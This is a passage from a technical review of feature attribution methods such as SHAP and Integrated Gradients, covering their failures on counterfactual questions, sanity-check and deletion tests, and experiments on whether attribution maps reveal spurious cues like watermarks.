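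For numerical outputs, the user has to decide how close counts as "the same", and the scores can depend heavily on that choice. For this example, the 2024 paper counts outputs as the same if they differ by at most 0.5. But 3/2 would then count as the same as 1, so x2 = 1 would also guarantee the prediction, and the corrected scores would be (1/2, 1/2). The paper's conclusion that only x1 guarantees the prediction requires a slightly smaller tolerance.

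The corrected scores also no longer divide the output among the features. They add up to 1 however far the prediction is from the average, so they can't show how much of an insurance premium comes from each feature. They are hard to compute exactly, even for some restricted models on which ordinary SHAP is fast. The program nuSHAP estimates them by sampling orders of the features. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. If no other input in the sample shares a feature's value, that feature passes the check automatically, whatever the model does on inputs outside the sample.

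Another correction, which takes less computation, runs ordinary SHAP on a function that outputs 1 if the model's prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. In the example, this gives 1/2 to x1 and 0 to x2, but it doesn't guarantee that irrelevant features score zero in general.

### How serious are these failures?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that its scores were never meant to predict the effect of a change. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, interpret the scores as contrastive explanations, which show why the model gave this prediction rather than those it gave to certain reference inputs. They illustrate this with a model for hiring movers that recommends only men who lift well. For such a man, changing either feature would reverse the recommendation. But marginal SHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, because 90% of the applicants in the background distribution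 are men, so being male does little to distinguish him from them.

The reply also makes sense of the zero for x1. Marginal SHAP is an average of comparisons with single inputs, and Merrick and Taly suggest looking at those comparisons separately. Here are the scores for (1, 1) against each of the four inputs:

| Reference input | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1/2 | 0 |
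| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

The score for x1 is zero because two opposite effects cancel out. The score for x2 comes entirely from the comparison with (0, 0), where switching on x2 alone would raise the output from −1/2 to 3/2. So x2 helps explain why the output is 1 instead of −1/2, even though changing x2 now would not change the output.

The definition of SHAP directly supports this reply, which is a convincing defence of the mathematics. But the practical objection still holds, because a comparison with other applicants isn't advice on what to change.

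Another defence is that such failures may be rare in trained models. Létoffé and colleagues ran the SHAP software on every input to six small decision trees, and it ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 inputs. But these trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compare SHAP with nuSHAP on trained models by measuring the overlap between their top five features, where 1 means identical rankings. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and essentially zero for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The two methods therefore often rank features differently, but this would show that SHAP was wrong only if the purpose was to find features that guarantee the prediction. The paper's call to reassess the most significant conclusions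 of research based on SHAP is too broad, because whether a study needs reassessing depends on what it concluded from the scores.

Better evidence on advice to applicants counts against the defence. Cheon and colleagues trained ordinary credit models, and SHAP's lists often contained no feature that would reverse the refusal if changed.

Choosing a baseline to suit the decision can bring the scores closer to the effects of changing the features. With a baseline of (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the running example scores of (1, 1). Moving x1 back to 1 lowers the output by 1, and so does moving x2 back to 0. The scores equal these effects because the function is linear between this baseline and the input. A baseline close to the input also gives different scores for the three functions that all gave x a score of 1. With a baseline of 1.9, the scores become 0.05, 0 and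 −0.1, which have the same signs as the slopes.

*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) builds on this idea by explaining the change in prediction between an input and a counterfactual, such as a version of a loan application that the model would approve. It computes Shapley values over small steps, the procedure that turns baseline SHAP into Integrated Gradients. The scores then add up to the change in prediction that the applicant wants. Each score may still differ from the effect of changing that feature alone, because two features can interact even over a short distance. Someone must also find an input that the model would approve before using the method, so the applicant already knows one set of changes that would work.

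### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

Even if we know exactly how changing a feature would change the prediction, the same change may not affect the real outcome. Suppose a network estimates the risk of pneumonia from chest X-rays, and a hospital where pneumonia is unusually common prints a watermark on its images. The watermark predicts pneumonia, so the network may learn to use it. Erasing the watermark from an image would then lower the predicted risk without making the patient any less ill.

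A high score for the watermark could alert a developer to this problem, and running the network with and without the watermark would confirm it. But neither the score nor the comparison measures an effect on the patient. Janzing and colleagues point out that the condition being predicted may even cause the features. Pneumonia, for example, causes cloudy patches on an X-ray, and retouching the patches would change the prediction but not the patient's illness.

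Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attribution with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses, and that studies rarely state the assumptions a causal reading would require.

Responsiveness scores have the same limit. They can show an applicant how to get a loan approved, but not how to become better able to repay it. The applicant who would have been approved with a lower income is an extreme case. The finding is correct about the model, but earning less is unlikely to make the loan easier to repay.

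## Do the scores find what a network relies on?

Suppose the scores for a picture of a dog assign most of the credit to the grass. The network may have relied on the grass, or the method may have credited the wrong pixels. Painting over the grass doesn't settle the question, because the network may react to the odd-looking paint. This difficulty led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms in 2017.

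Researchers have tried to test whether the scores find what a network relies on. Some scramble the network's weights and check whether the scores change. Others delete the highest-scoring features, with or without retraining the network, and see how its predictions change. A third approach is to build a network known to rely on a particular feature and check whether the scores identify it.

### Scrambling the network

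If a map stays the same when the network changes, it can't explain the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights in the last layer of an image classifier with random numbers, then did the same to the layer before it, and so on until no learned weights were left. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

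Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. Its map for a photograph of a bird still showed a recognisable bird after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original scores also stayed high if they ignored the scores' signs, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. The plain gradient passed the test, and guided back-propagation failed because its maps hardly changed. The test did not include SHAP.

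A workshop paper from the same year, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported only the similarity. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that much of the similarity came from how it was measured. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, so with a black baseline they score zero for every network. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the entries in each is set to zero. When Sundararajan and Taly ignored the scores' signs but left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and scrambled networks fell to about 0.4.

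The remaining 0.4 comes from the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each average slope by x_i − x′_i. With a black baseline, this factor is the pixel's brightness, regardless of the network. Multiplying an image of one digit by two different lists of random numbers gives scores with a rank correlation of 0.424. The map for a scrambled network is therefore roughly the picture multiplied by noise, and a viewer can still see the picture in it. Gradient times input has the same problem. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the gradient-times-input maps for a handwritten 3 all show a 3, whichever digit's score they explain.

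Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect of this factor by leaving it out. On an image classifier, the maps then looked random from the third scrambled layer onwards, and their similarity to the original was about half what it had been with the factor. Without the factor, maps from two SHAP methods, Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP, also changed when the researchers scrambled the weights. On a BERT model that classified film reviews, the Integrated Gradients scores changed with or without the factor. The researchers think this is because summing the entries of each word's embedding cancels most of the factor's effect.

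They recommend looking at maps both with and without the factor. The map without it shows average slopes and no longer satisfies completeness, so it measures something different. Maps with the factor resemble the input because they divide up the output, and this resemblance misleads people mainly when they judge an unsigned map by eye. The experiments used old classifiers, but the warning still applies to current networks because the factor is part of the formula.

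Later work showed that the scrambling test is a poor way to rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that if a picture contains a single object, a good map of the trained network should highlight it, but a map of a random network may highlight it too. They made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group. Guided back-propagation had failed the original test but passed this one, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

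Binder, Weber and colleagues proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that maps of pure noise do very well on the scrambling test, because it rewards any map that differs from the original. Scrambling may also change the network less than it seems to. In a residual network, some connections bypass each layer. The outputs before and after scrambling one layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When Binder and colleagues instead tested maps by covering parts of the image, guided back-propagation did much better than Integrated Gradients. The scrambling test can expose a method that ignores the network, but passing it is weak evidence that the scores are right.

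### Deleting the highest-scoring features

In a deletion test, the researcher removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and tracks how fast the network's confidence falls. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. The area under the confidence curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

Myana and colleagues ran both tests on six ImageNet classifiers in 2026. The table compares ordinary Integrated Gradients (IG) with Guided Integrated Gradients, which chooses its path step by step:

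| Network | Insertion, IG | Insertion, Guided | Deletion, IG | Deletion, Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.395 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.577 |
| EfficientNet | 0.359 | 0.382 | 0.477 | 0.560 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.169 | 0.356 | 0.467 | 0.563 |
| ViT-Base | 0.535 | 0.493 | 0.649 | 0.795 |
| EVA-02 | 0.561 | 0.552 | 0.726 | 0.841 |
| DeiT3 | 0.644 | 0.598 | 0.679 | 0.784 |

On MobileNetV4, the guided version scored twice as well on insertion but clearly worse on deletion, so which method wins depends on the test. Two newer methods beat ordinary Integrated Gradients in all twelve comparisons. They were IDGI, which weights pixels by their squared gradients, and Myana and colleagues' own entropy-regularised method.

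These tests use only the order of the scores, so a map could do well even if its scores are the wrong size. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) includes a measure that uses the sizes too. It adds up the scores in random sets of pixels and correlates the totals with how much the output drops when those pixels are removed.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) compares Kernel SHAP with Integrated Gradients on images. Kernel SHAP scored 80 patches per image, and its highest-scoring point fell on the object 96.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Integrated Gradients. But in a test that removed pixels in order of their scores, where lower is better, Kernel SHAP got 5.81 and Integrated Gradients 5.83. The plain gradient got 5.91 and SmoothGrad 5.17. Kernel SHAP was therefore much better at locating the object but hardly better at finding the pixels the output depended on.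 Scoring patches probably helped it locate the object, because a single noisy pixel can't get the highest score.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared deletion scores for eight versions of SHAP on tabular data, using models other than neural networks. The version with a baseline of zeros did best, scoring 0.11 against 0.19 for a baseline of average values (lower is better), although results varied a lot between datasets and models. But a good deletion score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is easy to read, since people in the same study found this version less clear than the average explanation.

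All of these tests still use altered inputs that may be unlike any the network was trained on, and the choice of replacement values can change how the methods rank.

### Retraining without the features

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the highest-scoring features from all of the data and trains a new network on the result, so the altered inputs are familiar to it. If the scores had found the important features, the new network should be much less accurate than the original.

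Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applied this test to two tables of data, one on incomes and one on credit card defaults. He averaged each method's scores over the training examples to rank the features, then replaced between 5% and 50% of them with their average values and retrained the network each time. The table converts his results into average accuracy over the whole range of removals, where lower is better for the attribution method:

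| Data | Original accuracy | After removal by IG | After removal by Deep SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 81.5% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Credit card defaults | 77.4% | 76.3% | 75.1% |

Integrated Gradients did slightly better on incomes and Deep SHAP on defaults. Katakam concludes that all five methods he tested find comparably important features. But accuracy fell by a few points at most, and because he didn't include a random ranking, it is hard to know whether any of the methods did better than chance.

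Retraining also means that the test measures how much information the data lose when inputs are deleted, which can be very different from what the original network used. If a model uses only x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1, marginal SHAP correctly gives all the credit to x1. But if we delete x1 and retrain, the new model uses x2 and loses no accuracy, so the correct ranking looks worthless. The test also evaluates an average ranking and provides little evidence about the scores for a single prediction.

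### Planting features in tabular data

A more direct approach is to generate the data from a known formula. Katakam made three sets of data with 20 features each, of which only five or six affected the correct class and the rest were noise. He trained networks on them and compared the size of each score with a standard derived from the formula:

| Task | Rank correlation, IG | Rank correlation, Deep SHAP | Credit on noise, IG | Credit on noise, Deep SHAP |
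|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.56 | 0.64 | 24.5% | 16.0% |
| Nonlinear | 0.40 | 0.51 | 45.3% | 40.9% |
| Interactions | 0.43 | 0.47 | 52.6% | 49.6% |

Both methods put less credit on noise than an even split would, which is 70% to 75%. Deep SHAP did better than Integrated Gradients on every task, perhaps because it averaged over 200 background examples while Integrated Gradients used a single baseline. Katakam's own method put the least credit on noise in all three tasks.

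Noise may have received half the credit partly because the networks used it. On the nonlinear and interaction tasks, the networks fitted every training label, including those changed by random errors, but classified only about 85% of new examples correctly. A network probably has to use the noise features to memorise those errors, and an accurate attribution method should then give these features credit. Katakam excluded misclassified examples for a similar reason, but a network can also use noise on examples it classifies correctly.

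The standard for correct scores is also questionable. For the two harder tasks, Katakam defined the correct scores as gradient times input on the true formula, the method that Integrated Gradients was meant to improve on. One of his formulas is sin(x1) + x2². At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.8, gradient times input gives 0.54 to x1 and 1.28 to x2. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP both give 0.84 to x1 and 0.64 to x2, which are the amounts the two terms add to the output. By Katakam's standard, both methods would rank the features in the wrong order even if the network had learned the formula perfectly.

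Researchers can also avoid relying on a formula by changing features inside a network and measuring the effect, as circuit-finding benchmarks do. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* did this for 116 internal features of a language model and found a correlation of about 0.28 between the size of the SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores and the size of the measured effects. SHAP's scores didn't reliably predict the direction of the effects.

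Comparisons on scientific data often don't test whether the scores find what a network relies on. The 2026 study of brain recordings, for example, measured how closely the methods agreed with each other. Katakam calls such evidence circular, since methods can agree and all be wrong.

### A watermark that the network may or may not use

In a 2019 demonstration, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark when a network was telling horses from cars. The watermark was more common in one class, and many people took this as proof that attribution can reveal a network's shortcuts. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the method would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

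They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs:

- In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue.
- In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information.
- In the third, there was no watermark.

The first group of networks did learn the shortcut. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar photographs, but only 79% of the time when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

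The researchers then compared the average size of the scores inside the watermarked area with the average over the whole picture. When the watermark was present, scores in that area were roughly twice the average size, whichever version the network had trained on. The watermark's presence explained 64% of the variation in this ratio for Integrated Gradients and 63% for Gradient SHAP. Whether the network had learned to use the watermark or had seen it equally often on cats and dogs explained only 2% for either method. A simple edge detector, which doesn't involve the network, produced similar maps.

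This result depends partly on how the researchers measured the scores. They used a baseline of zero, so bright pixels such as those in the watermark got larger scores. When they reversed the colour coding so that bright pixels had low values, Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area less credit, as did Integrated Gradients for the two groups of networks trained with watermarks. The researchers also ignored the signs of the scores. If a network treats the watermark as evidence for "dog", the watermark's scores for that class should add up to a positive total, so signed totals might separate the networks better.

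Networks trained without watermarks became less accurate when one appeared, so the watermark did affect their output, and some of the attribution to it may also have been correct. Even so, the experiment used the methods much as many people do, with default settings and unsigned maps. Under those conditions, a highlighted watermark was almost no evidence that the network had learned to rely on it.

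### Can users find a cue they don't know about?

In practice, a developer often doesn't know which watermark to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs to train networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then compared these networks' maps with those from normal networks, rating visual similarity on a scale where 1 means identical.

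When the picture contained the tag, Integrated Gradients usually highlighted it. For the networks that relied on the tag, the similarity between the method's maps and a map showing only the tag was 0.67 for hands, 0.47 for knees and 0.79 for dogs. For the normal networks, which ignored the tag, the similarity was 0.46, 0.41 and 0.77. On the dog photographs, a user would therefore have seen almost the same evidence of a shortcut whether or not the network used one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

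When the user had only pictures without the tag, the maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can't reliably reveal an unknown cue. The similarities are hard to interpret, because two normal networks trained separately might also produce rather different maps.

They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The study used SmoothGrad, so it isn't direct evidence about Integrated Gradients or SHAP. For a classifier that relied on a spurious cue, the median answer was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. Warning people about possible spurious cues didn't lower the median for SmoothGrad maps. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier had received both the warning and a different kind of explanation, which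 measures reliance on concepts that the user names in advance.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from Integrated Gradients maps alone. On networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for simple flat shapes and about 99% to 100% for pictures of three-dimensional shapes. For the three-dimensional shapes, it was almost as accurate on pictures that didn't contain the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would see nothing suspicious.

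This shows that a network's reliance on a cue can leave traces throughout its maps. But the classifier learned from 140 networks labeled by whether they relied on that cue. A developer who doesn't know what the cue is can't assemble such a collection, so the result doesn't yet provide a way to find an unknown cue.

### Which uses does the evidence support?

Someone who already suspects that a network relies on a particular cue can test this more directly, without an attribution map. To establish which of their networks relied on the tag, Adebayo and colleagues added it to pictures that didn't have it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the tag. They classified a network as reliant if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

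Attribution would therefore be most useful when nobody suspects the cue, but the experimental evidence is weakest for those cases. It sometimes works, as with the design fault in the chemistry network from 2017. Such successes show that the scores can point to possible faults, but not how often they miss a fault or indicate one that isn't there.

The evidence supports using the scores to decide what to test next, as long as someone then alters the input and runs the network again. Keeping the signs of the scores is also worthwhile, as is comparing the map with one from a network known not to use the suspected feature, if one is available. The evidence doesn't support approving a network because its maps look sensible, or choosing a method because it won a single benchmark. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method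 is most faithful. People can also manipulate explanations while barely changing the predictions, which gives auditors another reason for caution.
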